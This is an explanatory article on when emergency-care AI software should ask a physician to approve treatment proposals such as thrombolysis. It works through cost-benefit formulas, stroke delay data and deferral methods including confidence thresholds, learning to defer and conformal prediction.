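Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) note in *The threshold model revisited* that few clinicians use the model, because its thresholds often look implausibly far from the ones doctors act on. They also warn against counting an outcome twice, an easy mistake to make with AI. If a hospital called every proposal that ended in a bleed "wrong", and then counted the bleeding again as a harm of wrong proposals, it would exaggerate the value of checking. A proposal can be right even if the patient does badly, so in the calculation below, a proposal to treat is wrong if treatment would do more harm than good, on average, to patients like this one, given the facts a physician could establish in time.

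### A rule for asking

Suppose software proposes thrombolysis. The hospital can start the treatment at once or hold it until a physician answers. Asking the physician can turn out in four ways.

| Proposal | Physician's answer | Probability | What asking changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Refuses | q·c | The patient avoids a loss of L |
| Wrong | Approves | q·(1 − c) | Nothing: the patient gets the wrong treatment either way |
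| Right | Approves | (1 − q)·(1 − r) | The patient loses d·m to the delay |
| Right | Refuses | (1 − q)·r | The patient loses M, the whole benefit |

Here q is the chance that the proposal is wrong, c the chance that the physician catches a wrong proposal, and r the chance that she refuses a right one. The wait lasts m minutes, and each minute costs the patient d. Asking is worthwhile if the expected gain in the first row is larger than the expected losses in the last two:

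q·c·L > (1 − q)·[(1 − r)·d·m + r·M]

The table below applies the rule to two patients. The first is a clear case, like the man whom 131 of 132 British stroke teams would treat, and the second is borderline. All the inputs are invented except d, which comes from stroke research.

| Input | Clear patient | Borderline patient |
|---|---|---|
| q, chance that the proposal is wrong | 1% | 25% |
| c, chance that the physician catches a wrong proposal | 60% | 60% |
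| L, loss from wrong treatment | 400 days | 400 days |
| r, chance that the physician refuses a right proposal | 2% | 10% |
| M, loss from missing the right treatment | 200 days | 200 days |
| d, loss per minute of delay | 1.8 days | 1.8 days |
| m, minutes waited | 5 | 5 |

For the clear patient, the expected gain from asking a physician is 0.01 × 0.6 × 400 = 2.4 days of healthy life. The expected loss is 0.99 × (0.98 × 1.8 × 5 + 0.02 × 200), or about 12.7 days. Such patients would therefore lose about 10 days each on average. Even if the physician answered instantly, asking would still do more harm than good, because mistaken refusals alone would lose them about 4 days.

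For the borderline patient, asking a physician gains 0.25 × 0.6 × 400 = 60 days and loses 0.75 × (0.9 × 1.8 × 5 + 0.1 × 200), or about 21 days, for a net gain of about 39 days.

Asking about the borderline patient would still be worthwhile if the answer took up to about 37 minutes. Asking has no net benefit at that point, so 37 minutes is a poor target. This patient loses about 1.2 days for each extra minute of waiting and gains 1 day for each extra percentage point in the chance of catching an error. If the physician spends ten more minutes reaching the patient's daughter, and this raises the chance of catching an error from 60% to 80%, the patient gains 20 days and loses about 12. If she spends the ten minutes rereading the same screen, the patient loses the 12 days and gains nothing.

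### What a minute of delay costs

The figure of 1.8 days comes from Meretoja, Keshtkaran and colleagues (2014), in *Stroke Thrombolysis*. They used the results of randomised trials to estimate how disabled 2,258 thrombolysis patients in Australia and Finland would have been if treatment had begun sooner, then converted the difference into days of healthy life. Each minute saved would have added 1.8 days on average (prediction interval 0.9 to 2.7), so a quarter of an hour would have added about a month. The gain varied widely between patients. For a severe stroke, it was 0.6 days per minute at age 80 and 3.5 days at age 50.

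These lifetimes are modelled, since nobody followed the patients until they died. Kawano, Bivard and colleagues, in *Perfusion computed tomography in patients with stroke thrombolysis*, also projected lifetimes from disability at three months, but they measured the effect of delay directly in 772 patients treated with alteplase. Each minute saved added 4.4 days to the projected lifetime, or 3.2 days after adjustment for age, sex and severity (confidence interval 0.6 to 5.8). The confidence interval includes Meretoja's estimate.

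The effect was no longer significant once Kawano and colleagues also adjusted for what brain scans showed, such as how much tissue had already died and how much the treatment saved. Speed may still matter, because fast treatment helps by saving brain tissue. Adjusting for the tissue saved therefore removes most of the benefit the researchers were trying to measure.

When the drug reopened the blocked artery, each minute saved was worth 10.9 days, but when the artery stayed blocked, faster treatment brought no measurable gain. The artery reopened in about 40% of the patients whom doctors scanned again. Nobody can tell beforehand whose artery will reopen, so a hospital deciding whether to wait for a physician's check has to use the average gain across all patients.

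*Construction and application of a time-saving mode in China* cites a similar figure, 4.2 days a minute, for strokes caused by a blocked large artery. With a d of 4.2 to 4.4, asking a physician would still be right for the borderline patient, but the longest worthwhile wait would fall from 37 minutes to about 15.

The British registry study by Pearn and colleagues provides a check that doesn't rely on life expectancy. In their model, each minute of delay lowered the odds of an excellent recovery by about 0.27%. If 1,000 patients each had a 35% chance of such a recovery, about three fewer would recover that well after a five-minute wait. People with severe strokes had more to gain from the drug at first, but their benefit shrank faster, reaching zero after 314 minutes, compared with 351 minutes for people with milder strokes. *Timing and outcome prediction of intravenous thrombolysis in posterior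 circulation stroke* reports that, in an Austrian registry of strokes at the back of the brain, the advantage of early treatment ended at 282 minutes.

*Door-to-Needle Optimization in Acute Ischemic Stroke* (Chaudhary, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors need to treat about five patients to produce one extra good recovery if they start within 90 minutes, nine if they start between 90 minutes and three hours, and fifteen after that. But the relative increase in fatal bleeding is about the same in all three periods.

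So M falls over time while L stays roughly the same, which raises the treatment threshold. If M fell to a third of its value, from 200 days to 67, the threshold would rise from 67% to 86%. The borderline patient, whose treatment has a 75% chance of being right, would be above the threshold early on but below it later.

A long wait can therefore turn a right proposal into a wrong one, which the formula misses because it subtracts the same loss for every minute. Nguyen, Cavalcante and colleagues (2026) give a possible example in *Cost-Effectiveness of Thrombectomy With or Without Alteplase in Large Vessel Occlusion Stroke*. They used data from six trials of patients who went straight to a hospital that could remove the clot by catheter. Among patients who could have alteplase within 140 minutes of stroke onset, 58% of those given it before the procedure were independent after 90 days, compared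 with 52% of those who had the procedure alone. From 200 minutes on, the figures were 37% and 42%. The later difference could be chance, but they conclude that alteplase stops being worthwhile for these patients somewhere between 170 and 200 minutes, depending on the country. If software proposes alteplase for such a patient at 165 minutes and a physician approves it at 200, the drug may no longer be worthwhile.

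### Which inputs change the answer

The next table changes one input at a time for the borderline patient and keeps the others fixed.

| Input | Value used | Asking stops being worthwhile if it is |
|---|---|---|
| q, wrong proposals | 25% | Below about 10% |
| c, errors caught | 60% | Below 21% |
| L, loss from wrong treatment | 400 days | Below about 140 days |
| r, mistaken refusals | 10% | Above 37% |
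| M, loss from missed treatment | 200 days | Above about 720 days |
| d, loss per minute | 1.8 days | Above about 13 days |
| m, minutes waited | 5 | Above 37 |

No published estimate of d comes near 13 days, so the research on delay helps settle how long to wait, but not whether to ask about this patient. For the clear patient, d matters even less, because asking would be a mistake even if delay did no harm. It would still be a mistake if the physician caught every error, since the gain would rise only from 2.4 days to 4. Asking would become worthwhile if the proposal were wrong more than about 5% of the time, or if a wrong treatment took away nearly six years of healthy life. Either change alone would be enough.

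The difference between the two patients therefore comes mostly from the chance that the proposal is wrong, which researchers have not measured for thrombolysis. They also have not measured c and r for physicians reviewing thrombolysis proposals in real emergencies. These two are hard to improve separately, because a more suspicious physician will catch more bad proposals but also refuse more good ones.

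In the extreme case, a physician's refusals are unrelated to whether the proposal is right, so c and r are equal. This could happen at a hospital where her answer depends more on local habit than on the patient. Even if she answers instantly, her refusals then help only if the treatment was already below its threshold. For the borderline patient, the treatment is above its threshold, so the physician's refusals do net harm.

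Trials give some idea of L. *Effect of treatment delay age and stroke severity* pooled 6,756 patients from nine trials of alteplase. According to TheNNT's summary of the results, *Tissue Plasminogen Activator (tPA) For Acute Ischemic Stroke*, treatment within three hours raised the rate of fatal bleeding in the brain from 0.3% to 2.8%. If a patient who dies loses ten years of healthy life, the extra risk of 2.5 percentage points equals an average loss of about 91 days. An L of 400 days therefore describes a patient with more than four times that extra risk and no offsetting benefit.

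Other mistakes do far less harm. If the patient turns out to have a migraine or a seizure, with the 0.5% risk of bleeding that Prabhakaran and colleagues report, L would be only about 18 days even if every bleed were fatal. But if the software overlooks bleeding already visible on the scan, L could be years. A hospital should therefore work out q and L separately for each kind of error, because a physician who catches many migraines but misses the bleeds will have a high c and do patients little good.

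### Withholding treatment needs the same test

Software can also be wrong when it proposes no treatment, and a rule that requires sign-off only for actions lets those mistakes pass.

Omissions are a serious problem in emergency care even without AI. Pearn and colleagues report that English and Welsh hospitals gave thrombolysis to between 1% and 28% of their emergency stroke patients in 2021/22. The median was 10.4%, about half the health service's goal of 20%, partly because some stroke teams were reluctant to give the treatment.

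Anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, is a starker example. Doctors agree that adrenaline is the first treatment. Anaphylaxis UK's *Early adrenaline use remains key in child anaphylaxis, study says* (2026) describes a study of British children who died from reactions to food. In 74% of cases, the child had received one dose of adrenaline or none before cardiac arrest. The study included only deaths, so it can't show how many of these children would have survived with more adrenaline.

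The rule for checking a proposal to withhold treatment is similar, but the delay falls on different people. If the patient shouldn't have the drug, waiting for the physician costs nothing. If the patient should have it, the physician can restore the benefit, minus what the wait has already destroyed. Let q now be the chance that withholding is wrong, c the chance that the physician catches this, and r the chance that she orders treatment for someone who should not have it. Asking is worthwhile if

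q·c·(M − d·m) > (1 − q)·r·L

In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, the software proposes no treatment and is wrong about 30 of them. If nobody checks, those 30 lose 6,000 days in total. With c at 60%, a physician correctly orders treatment for 18 of the 30, who gain 191 days each after a five-minute wait. With r at 10%, she also orders treatment for 7 of the other 70, who should not have it and lose 400 days each. The total gain is about 3,400 days and the loss is 2,800, so checking is just about worthwhile.

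With these inputs, a proposal to withhold the drug needs a physician's check when its chance of error is above about 26%, compared with about 10% for a proposal to treat. The thresholds differ mainly because wrong treatment is twice as harmful as missed treatment in the invented figures. As with Pauker and Kassirer's test, asking is worthwhile in a middle range of probabilities. The software could give the drug without asking when treatment is at least 90% likely to be right, and withhold it without asking when treatment is less than 26% likely to be right.

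Wrongly withholding treatment is also harder to detect afterwards. When a patient bleeds a few hours after an injection, people examine the injection, but a patient disabled after an untreated stroke looks like any other patient with a bad stroke. A hospital that learned only from visible harm would keep raising its estimate of q for treatment and never correct its estimate for withholding, so its software would withhold treatment more and more often.

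### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts 400 lost days the same whether or not anyone could still have prevented part of the loss. A hospital could start an alteplase infusion while asking for a physician's approval, since staff can stop the infusion partway. They can't take back a tenecteplase injection, which is a reason to ask before giving it, but brain tissue that dies during the wait doesn't recover either.

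Patients also differ in what they fear. Djulbegovic and colleagues account for this by multiplying the harm of treatment by the weight the patient gives it. If the borderline patient fears a bleed twice as much as the standard figures assume, L becomes 800 days and the treatment threshold rises from 67% to 80%. Treatment has a 75% chance of being right, so it is no longer worthwhile. Software with a perfect estimate of the bleeding risk would still get this decision wrong unless somebody had asked the patient how much they feared a bleed, and for some patients asking is the most useful thing a physician can do during the wait.

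Measuring loss in days of life also raises a question of fairness, because a minute's delay takes fewer days from an 80-year-old than from a 50-year-old. Even by the formula's own logic, this doesn't mean older people can wait longer for an answer. They also have fewer years to lose to a bleed, and if L, M and d all shrink in proportion, the longest worthwhile wait stays the same.

The calculation also omits the physician's other patients. If she leaves someone in shock to review a proposal, the harm to that person should count against requiring her approval.

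Finally, software can repeat the same mistake for many patients. A tired doctor may overlook apixaban on one medication list, but software that can't read a clinic's code for apixaban will overlook the drug for every patient from that clinic, at every hospital that uses the software. Its average error rate might still be 1%, which would seem to justify acting without approval. A hospital should therefore estimate q for groups of patients it can recognise, as well as for all patients together.

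When the software repeats an error, a physician's check can also help other patients, because one catch can expose the flaw. Suppose 100 hospitals each use the software for 200 clear cases a year, and a single flaw makes 1% of the proposals wrong, or 200 in total. If physicians reviewed one case in ten, they would see about 20 of these, and at a c of 60% they would catch 12, or one a month. Somebody would have to collect the refusals from all the hospitals and notice the pattern. Finding repeated errors is therefore a good reason to review clear cases, but the reviews could happen the next morning, so it is a weak reason to make patients wait.

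### Five other emergency treatments

The same inputs vary greatly between emergency treatments.

| Treatment | When staff consider it | What waiting risks | What wrong treatment risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose for low blood sugar | A low reading in a confused or unconscious patient | Continued confusion, seizures, brain damage | Usually a temporary rise in blood sugar |
| Adrenaline for anaphylaxis | Trouble breathing, collapse or other signs of a severe reaction | Cardiac arrest within minutes | Usually brief tremor, palpitations or anxiety |
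| Intubation | Failing breathing or an airway that may close | Lack of oxygen | Low blood pressure, lack of oxygen, cardiac arrest |
| Reversal of a blood thinner | Dangerous bleeding in someone who takes one | A growing bleed | New clots, including strokes |
| Thrombolysis for a clot in the lungs | A large clot that strains the heart | Collapse of the circulation | Bleeding, including in the brain |

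Low blood sugar is the easiest to confirm, because a finger-prick test measures it directly. *Altered Mental Status*, a review of the protocols of all 33 California ambulance agencies, found that most treat below 60 milligrams per decilitre and none recommends giving sugar without evidence of low blood sugar. Patients usually become fully alert 1 to 10 minutes after glucose into a vein, or 10 to 30 minutes after an injection of glucagon, a hormone that raises blood sugar. Many crews have switched from a 50% glucose solution to a 10% one, which is less likely to raise blood sugar too far or cause harm by leaking out of the vein. An ambulance study cited in *A Comparative Effectiveness of Intravenous Fluids and Insulin Regimens* found that patients given the stronger solution arrived with higher blood sugar, but hospital admissions and deaths did not differ. L is therefore small, and a second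 finger-prick would catch a false reading faster than a physician could.

With adrenaline, d is very large. In the study of children who died, cardiac arrest came on average 14 minutes after the first symptoms, so a five-minute wait would have used up more than a third of that time. An international panel's 2025 recommendations, summarised in NEJM Clinician, advise people in the community to give adrenaline for any cardiovascular or neurological symptom of an allergic reaction, even dizziness. *CSACI position statement*, from Canadian allergy specialists, adds that heart disease does not rule out adrenaline, because no other drug can replace it.

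The risk of adrenaline depends on how staff give it. *Optimizing Adrenaline Administration in Anaphylaxis* (Ebisawa, Muraro and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of emergency departments in which 1.3% of patients had heart or circulation problems after an injection into muscle, compared with 10% after a rapid injection into a vein. Doctors may have chosen the vein for sicker patients, and *Evidence update for the treatment of anaphylaxis* found no trials that compared the two routes during a reaction. But all the overdoses in the emergency department study followed rapid injection into a vein. A rule requiring a physician's approval for adrenaline regardless of route would therefore cover two quite different risks. The physician's approval might also be a poor check on the dose, since Ebisawa and colleagues report that only 61% of physicians could work out the right volume from the concentration.

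Intubation is dangerous even when it is the right choice. DeMasi, Casey and Semler (2025), in *Evidence-based Emergency Tracheal Intubation*, report that nearly 40% of critically ill adults have low oxygen, low blood pressure or a cardiac arrest during the procedure. Cardiac arrest occurred in 1.0 to 3.1% of patients in three of the studies gathered in *Major Adverse Events Associated With Emergency Endotracheal Intubation in Adult Patients*, but in about 12% in another. Some of these people would have deteriorated anyway, so the figures overstate the harm of the procedure. Someone skilled has to be at the bedside to intubate, and that person can usually judge the proposal while preparing the equipment. If so, m is close to zero, and asking for approval does little harm even when the patient is very ill.

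Reversing a blood thinner raises almost the same difficulty as the case of the woman on apixaban. If her scan had shown bleeding, software might have proposed an antidote, and the doctors would again have needed to know whether she had taken her tablet. If there was no apixaban in her blood, the antidote couldn't have helped her but might still have raised her risk of a new clot. If she had taken the tablet, the bleed might have grown while they tried to find out.

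Thrombolysis for a clot in the lungs uses the same drugs as thrombolysis for stroke and has the same risk of bleeding in the brain. Whether the benefit justifies that risk depends mainly on the patient's circulation. When blood pressure has collapsed, the patient may die within the hour, so both M and d are large and doctors accept a considerable risk of bleeding. When blood pressure is holding, most patients do well on ordinary blood thinners, and doctors can watch closely and keep the stronger drug in reserve. A physician then has time to answer, but blood pressure can collapse or recover within minutes, so an approval or refusal may soon be out of date.

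## How a system recognises the cases it should hand to a physician

A hospital can't tell in advance which of the software's proposals are wrong, so it can't limit physician sign-off to those. The software has to choose cases for review using signs it can check in seconds, such as a blood thinner on the patient's medication list or a low probability for its own answer. Researchers call handing these cases to a physician "deferral".

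### Fixed rules

The simplest method is a list of conditions that staff write in advance. For thrombolysis, the list could follow the guideline's bands of bleeding risk and add two rules about the quality of the record.

| What the record shows | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An absolute contraindication | Blocks the drug | Bleeding on the scan |
| A relative contraindication | Asks for sign-off | Apixaban within the past 48 hours |
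| Missing data | Asks for sign-off | No time at which the patient was last well |
| Conflicting data | Asks for sign-off | An onset time later than the emergency call |

Anyone can read such a list and see why the software stopped, and the rules apply however confident the model is. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) built similar checks into Decision2Care, an agent they tested on the records of 546 emergency admissions to a Boston hospital. One patient with appendicitis had a listed allergy to the antibiotic cefaclor. The agent first chose metronidazole with ceftriaxone, and the allergy check flagged ceftriaxone because it is related to cefaclor. The check also flagged the agent's next choice, cefazolin, then accepted ciprofloxacin.

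An automatic block works best when the contraindication is certain, but the guideline presents some contraindications with more certainty than others, and the patient's record may be wrong. The software should therefore alert a physician whenever it blocks the drug, because otherwise nobody will review the block.

Fixed rules work poorly when several small doubts add up, as they do for the patient with a mild stroke and an estimated onset time. Neither the guideline's bands nor the two rules about the record would send his case to a physician. The hospital could add a rule for that combination, but 20 yes-or-no facts make 190 possible pairs, and someone would have to judge each one.

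More rules also mean more interruptions. If ten rules each applied independently to 5% of patients, about 40% of patients would need sign-off.

A system can't apply a rule to a fact that nobody recorded. *Automation complacency* (Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of software that finds a patient fit to go home and have physical therapy there. The patient can't walk even on level ground and lives up several flights of stairs, but the stairs aren't in the medical record.

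### Confidence thresholds

Many models give a probability for each possible answer, so the software can refer a case to a physician whenever the highest probability is below a threshold. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) traces this idea to C. K. Chow, who worked out the best threshold in papers from 1957 and 1970.

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and asking a physician costs λ, a smaller amount. If the best answer has a probability p of being right, acting on it costs 1 − p on average. Asking is cheaper when 1 − p is greater than λ, which gives Chow's rule: ask if

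p < 1 − λ

If asking a physician does a tenth as much harm as an error, the software should ask whenever p is below 90%. This rule assumes that all errors are equally harmful. When wrongly giving a drug and wrongly withholding it do different amounts of harm, as in the sign-off calculation for stroke, the two decisions need different thresholds.

Chow's rule also assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that answers given a 90% probability are right about 90% of the time. GPT-4's predictions in Haifa ranked patients well but greatly overstated their risk of death. If a model's "95%" answers are right only 80% of the time, a threshold of 90% still accepts all of them.

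A system can be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated for a small group. Suppose it gives 1,000 answers, each with a stated probability of 90%. It is right for 92% of the 900 patients with common conditions, but for only 72% of the 100 patients with rare ones. Exactly 90% of all the answers are right, yet the error rate is more than three times higher for patients with rare conditions. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a study in which such uneven calibration made deferral harmful for under-represented conditions, even though the average calibration error looked small.

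Decision2Care chooses diagnoses from a list and gives each a probability. On real records, 86.5% of its diagnoses were right. Bao and colleagues set a confidence threshold of 0.70 so that the system would keep about half of the cases. In the main run, it kept 269 admissions and got 265 of them right (98.5%). The other 277, of which it got 210 right and 67 wrong, would have gone to a clinician.

This result is useful because a clinician who reviewed half the cases would have seen 94% of the errors. But the researchers checked only whether confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, not whether the scores were calibrated. A score of 0.70 therefore can't be read as a 70% chance of being right, and another hospital would have to find its own threshold.

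### Learning when the physician is likely to be right

Low confidence is a good reason to ask a physician only if the physician would do better. Suppose the software is right 60% of the time about one kind of patient and physicians are right 55% of the time. Asking them would take time and make the decisions slightly worse. For another kind of patient, the software might be right 90% of the time and physicians 98%, so asking could be worthwhile even though the software is fairly confident. In a method called learning to defer, a second model uses past cases to estimate how likely the software and the physician are to be right, then sends each new case to the one likely to do better.

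The best-known medical example is CoDoC, from researchers at Google and DeepMind. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) described it in a preprint, and *Nature Medicine* published the final version in 2023. CoDoC uses the output of an existing diagnostic model without changing the model. For each past case, it needs the model's confidence score, the clinician's reading and the true diagnosis. From these it estimates how often the model and the clinicians were right at each score, smoothing the estimates because few cases share exactly the same score. It then defers new cases to clinicians when the model's score falls in a range where clinicians did better.

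The main test of CoDoC used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres. Biopsies confirmed breast cancer in 414 of the women within 39 months. Two people normally read each mammogram, sometimes with a third opinion. When CoDoC decided which mammograms needed these human readings, their number fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per case, and the system found about the same share of cancers. The abstract reports 25% fewer false alarms, but the detailed results suggest a fall of about a fifth, from 3.9% to 3.1% of the women without cancer.

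The researchers also tried CoDoC with five commercial programs that look for tuberculosis on chest X-rays, using data on 23,954 people in Dhaka. It reduced false alarms for three of them. For the two most accurate programs, deferral brought almost no improvement, even when the researchers gave it an unfair advantage by fitting it to the test data. These programs were so much better than the radiologists that handing over cases wasn't worthwhile in any range of confidence scores.

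CoDoC made these decisions on old images, and Google DeepMind (2023) called the medical settings hypothetical. Screening is also an easier setting than emergency stroke care, because a mammogram can wait until the afternoon and a biopsy can later show whether the model or the radiologist was right. No test can show afterwards whether the woman on apixaban should have had the stroke drug, so CoDoC can't learn from her case whether the model or the physician was right.

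Later results are mixed. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used 324 chest X-rays that several radiologists had read both with and without AI help. The AI alone was 92.0% accurate and the radiologists alone 91.9%. Ordinary learning to defer did no better than the AI alone. With a third option, in which a radiologist reads the image with the AI's help, accuracy rose to 97.5% while radiologists handled 38% of the cases.

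The second model did equally well when its only input was the name of the finding, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart. It seems to have learned which reader is best at each finding, and hardly anything about which patients' cases are doubtful. A hospital could get much the same benefit from a fixed rule for each finding.

The choice of physician can matter too. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) proposes a method that accepts the model's answer if the model's confidence is high enough and otherwise uses the experts' past mistakes to pick the one best suited to the case. This would suit thrombolysis, where the right specialist depends on the contraindication.

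These methods generally assume that clinicians decide deferred cases as they would without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 American clinicians, who chose treatments for written cases based on real patients with acute breathing failure. On the questions where the AI was usually wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI, but only 50% of the time when they saw its wrong predictions. When the software hid the predictions and displayed "the model defers to you", accuracy partly recovered, but clinicians missed necessary treatments significantly more often than without AI.

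Everyone did the cases without AI first, so tiredness or the order of the cases may explain part of the difference. Still, if stroke physicians reacted the same way, a rule meant to protect patients whose cases are uncertain from a dangerous drug would also leave more of them untreated. Hospitals should therefore measure how physicians decide both on their own and when they know the software has deferred a case to them.

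### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of answers instead of one, and the user chooses how often the set should contain the right answer. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) gives the example of a patient whose set at the 95% level contains diseases B and D. The set is wrong if the patient has disease C.

The usual method uses a trained model and a calibration set, which is a separate group of past cases with known answers. For each of these cases, the software looks up the probability that the model assigned to the right answer. Suppose this probability was at least 20% in 95% of the cases. For a new patient, the software then lists every answer that the model considers at least 20% likely. If the model assigns 90% to "treat" and 10% to "withhold", the list contains only "treat". If it assigns them 65% and 35%, the list contains both, and the case goes to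 a physician.

In a hypothetical example, the software assesses 1,000 stroke patients at the 95% level. The set contains only "treat" for 620, only "withhold" for 230, and both for 150. The software acts alone in the 850 cases with a single answer, and physicians decide the other 150.

About 50 of the 1,000 sets will not contain the right answer. A set with both answers always contains it, so all 50 errors must be among the 850 patients whom nobody reviews. Their error rate is 50 ÷ 850, or about 5.9%. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues derived the general formula:

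error rate among single answers = (ε − E) ÷ S

Here ε is the share of sets that may be wrong, S is the share with a single answer, and E is the share with no answer. A set is empty when neither answer fits the past cases well. This suggests an unusual patient, so these cases should also go to a physician. The example has no empty sets, so the formula gives 0.05 ÷ 0.85.

Under the formula, if coverage stays at 95% while more cases go to physicians, the error rate among the remaining cases rises. *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) contains an extreme example, in which the prediction sets included the right answer almost 90% of the time, but 72.7% of them contained both possible outcomes. All the errors were therefore among the other 27.3%, so roughly 37% of the single answers must have been wrong. A hospital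 told only that coverage was 90% might let the software act on those answers.

The overall level also doesn't control which errors occur. If 40 of the 50 errors in the stroke example were among the 230 patients with the answer "withhold", about 17% of those patients would wrongly go without the drug. Researchers can set the level separately for patients who should and should not have treatment, but they need enough past cases of each kind.

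Li and Yu (2026) point out in *Certify, Report, or Refuse* that a set of possible diagnoses can contain the right one and still lead to a harmful action. If a set includes both melanoma and a harmless mole, for example, the system might still choose routine follow-up. They added a penalty for harmful actions in patients who probably had a severe condition. On old chest X-rays from a COVID-19 dataset, the share of patients with a serious abnormality for whom the system would have taken no action fell from 4.68% to 0.54%. The system would also have taken more unnecessary action for other patients, although less than if it had always chosen the cautious option.

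Rare groups of patients are harder to protect because there are fewer cases to test on. In a test on skin images, one method made no harmful errors in 42 cases of squamous cell carcinoma, but the researchers calculated that its true error rate could be as high as 21.6%. This limit was so high partly because they tested many versions at once. Even a single, simple test needs about 300 cases without an error to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. Few hospitals would soon treat that many patients with thrombolysis within 48 hours of a DOAC dose.

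With a small calibration set, a hospital can also misjudge coverage across all its patients. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) aimed for 90% coverage on images of colon tissue. With only ten calibration cases, 19% of their attempts gave coverage below 85%. Average coverage across all attempts was still above 90%, as the theory guarantees, but a hospital that calibrates its software only once could get one of the low results. With 200 cases, the large shortfalls disappeared.

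For thrombolysis, someone also has to label the correct treatment decision for each case in the calibration set. If the labels are one hospital's past decisions, 95% coverage means only that the prediction sets will include, 95% of the time, what that hospital would have done.

### When the software is confidently wrong

A confidence threshold does not catch an error that the model rates as almost certainly right. Bao and colleagues traced each of Decision2Care's four confident errors to a single imaging report. The agent's confidence in its diagnosis was between 0.23 and 0.47 before the report and between 0.72 and 0.85 after it. One patient had pancreatitis caused by gallstones, but the ultrasound report described the findings as "compatible with acute cholecystitis" (an inflamed gallbladder), and the agent chose that diagnosis.

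Nobody had ordered a pancreatic enzyme test for this work-up. When the researchers added the enzyme result from the hospital record, the system's diagnosis was still wrong, but its confidence fell to 0.62, low enough to send the case to a clinician. A fixed rule requiring an enzyme test before any confident diagnosis of upper abdominal pain would therefore have caught an error that the confidence threshold missed.

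Wrong inputs are especially dangerous in stroke care. Suppose a man's symptoms began at 5:40, but a nurse types 9:40. At 10:40, the software counts one hour since onset instead of five and proposes the drug with high confidence, although the standard window has closed. If the ambulance service logged the emergency call at 9:15, before the recorded onset, a rule for conflicting data would catch the mistake. If the call came at 9:50, it would be consistent with either onset time, and only someone who asked the family again would discover the mistake.

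Bao and colleagues also tested their agent with misleading inputs by replacing the decisive test results with normal ones. Its overall accuracy fell to 22%. Its confidence also fell, so it kept only 4.2% of the cases, but it got 16% of those wrong, compared with 1.5% when the inputs were correct. The threshold still caught most of the errors, but the hospital could no longer trust the cases that passed it.

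Physicians can introduce misleading inputs as well. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) found that what clinicians tell an AI can make its recommendations better or worse. If a physician types in her suspicion and the software agrees, its agreement is weak evidence that she was right.

Confidence scores can also become unreliable in a new population. Dvijotham and colleagues' breast cancer model was less accurate when they applied it to women at another American screening centre. After they tuned CoDoC on local cases, it still did better than both the model and the radiologists, and they report that even 40 local cases were enough for it to improve on the model. *OmniMed-Jev* warns that conformal guarantees also weaken when patients differ from those in the calibration set. A stroke unit should therefore recheck its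 thresholds if it starts to receive patients from a new rural region or switches from alteplase to tenecteplase.

When asked how sure it is, a language model writes a number the same way it writes any other text, and that number may have little to do with how often the model is right. A hospital also cannot count on the model to decline when it should. *OmniMed-Jev* summarises two 2026 studies as showing that models' refusals to answer are almost unrelated to their accuracy, and that models rarely refuse where it matters clinically.

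Asking the model several times works better. Bao and colleagues compared their agent, Decision2Care, with three language models that worked up every case five times, and measured each model's confidence by how well its five diagnoses agreed. Among the 269 cases with the most agreement, the models made 3 to 9 errors each, about as many as Decision2Care's 4. But one work-up took more than 90 seconds, while Decision2Care took about 2, so in an emergency the five work-ups would have to run at the same time. The five diagnoses can also agree because every run read the same wrong onset time.

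### Approval thresholds proposed for clinical agents

*Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, a 2026 review of kidney care by Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn, describes agents that carry out or propose actions within limits set by the hospital and escalate other cases to clinicians. Such an agent might write notes, sort messages and arrange referrals. The review is a conceptual plan and does not work out a threshold for any particular treatment.

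Cohen, Adler and Nissanholtz-Gannot (2026), in *A Multidisciplinary Model for Risk Management and Detection of Ageist Bias*, make a more specific proposal, an "Autonomous High-Load Safety Mode" that would switch on for acute cases, or when measures such as intensive care occupancy, queue length or patients per clinician passed a limit the hospital chose. They worry that AI will recommend less care for older people because of their age alone, and that overloaded staff won't notice.

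In this mode, the software would calculate how much the patient's age contributed to each recommendation, using a method such as SHAP, which the British researchers used to compare stroke teams. If age contributed more than a fixed limit, the software would hold back the recommendation and produce a cautious substitute based on the patient's physical condition. The attending physician could confirm or override the substitute, and a committee would review the case later. The software could not on its own start an irreversible treatment or deny anyone access to care.

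Cohen and colleagues illustrate the idea with an imaginary 79-year-old who needs a ventilator. The AI recommends giving him low priority because of his age, the safety mode suppresses that recommendation, and a physician admits him to intensive care. They acknowledge that the mode could also suppress a valid recommendation. This could easily happen with thrombolysis, because age affects both how much a patient can benefit from the drug and how much a delay harms them.

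The mode sensibly restricts the software more tightly when staff have the least time to check it. But an injection of tenecteplase is irreversible, so under this proposal it would have to wait for a physician just when physicians are hardest to reach. Going without the drug during that wait can also cause irreversible harm. The proposal bars the software from denying care, but it has no rule for what should happen if the physician fails to answer in time.

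None of these researchers has tested an approval threshold on patients under treatment. Cohen and colleagues offer only a thought experiment, and the results for CoDoC and Decision2Care come from old records. A hospital could start by running a threshold alongside normal care without letting it affect treatment, but physicians would have to judge a random sample of the cases the software would not have deferred to them. If they judged only the deferred cases, the hospital would not learn how many wrong proposals had passed the threshold.

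## What physicians catch and miss when they review AI recommendations

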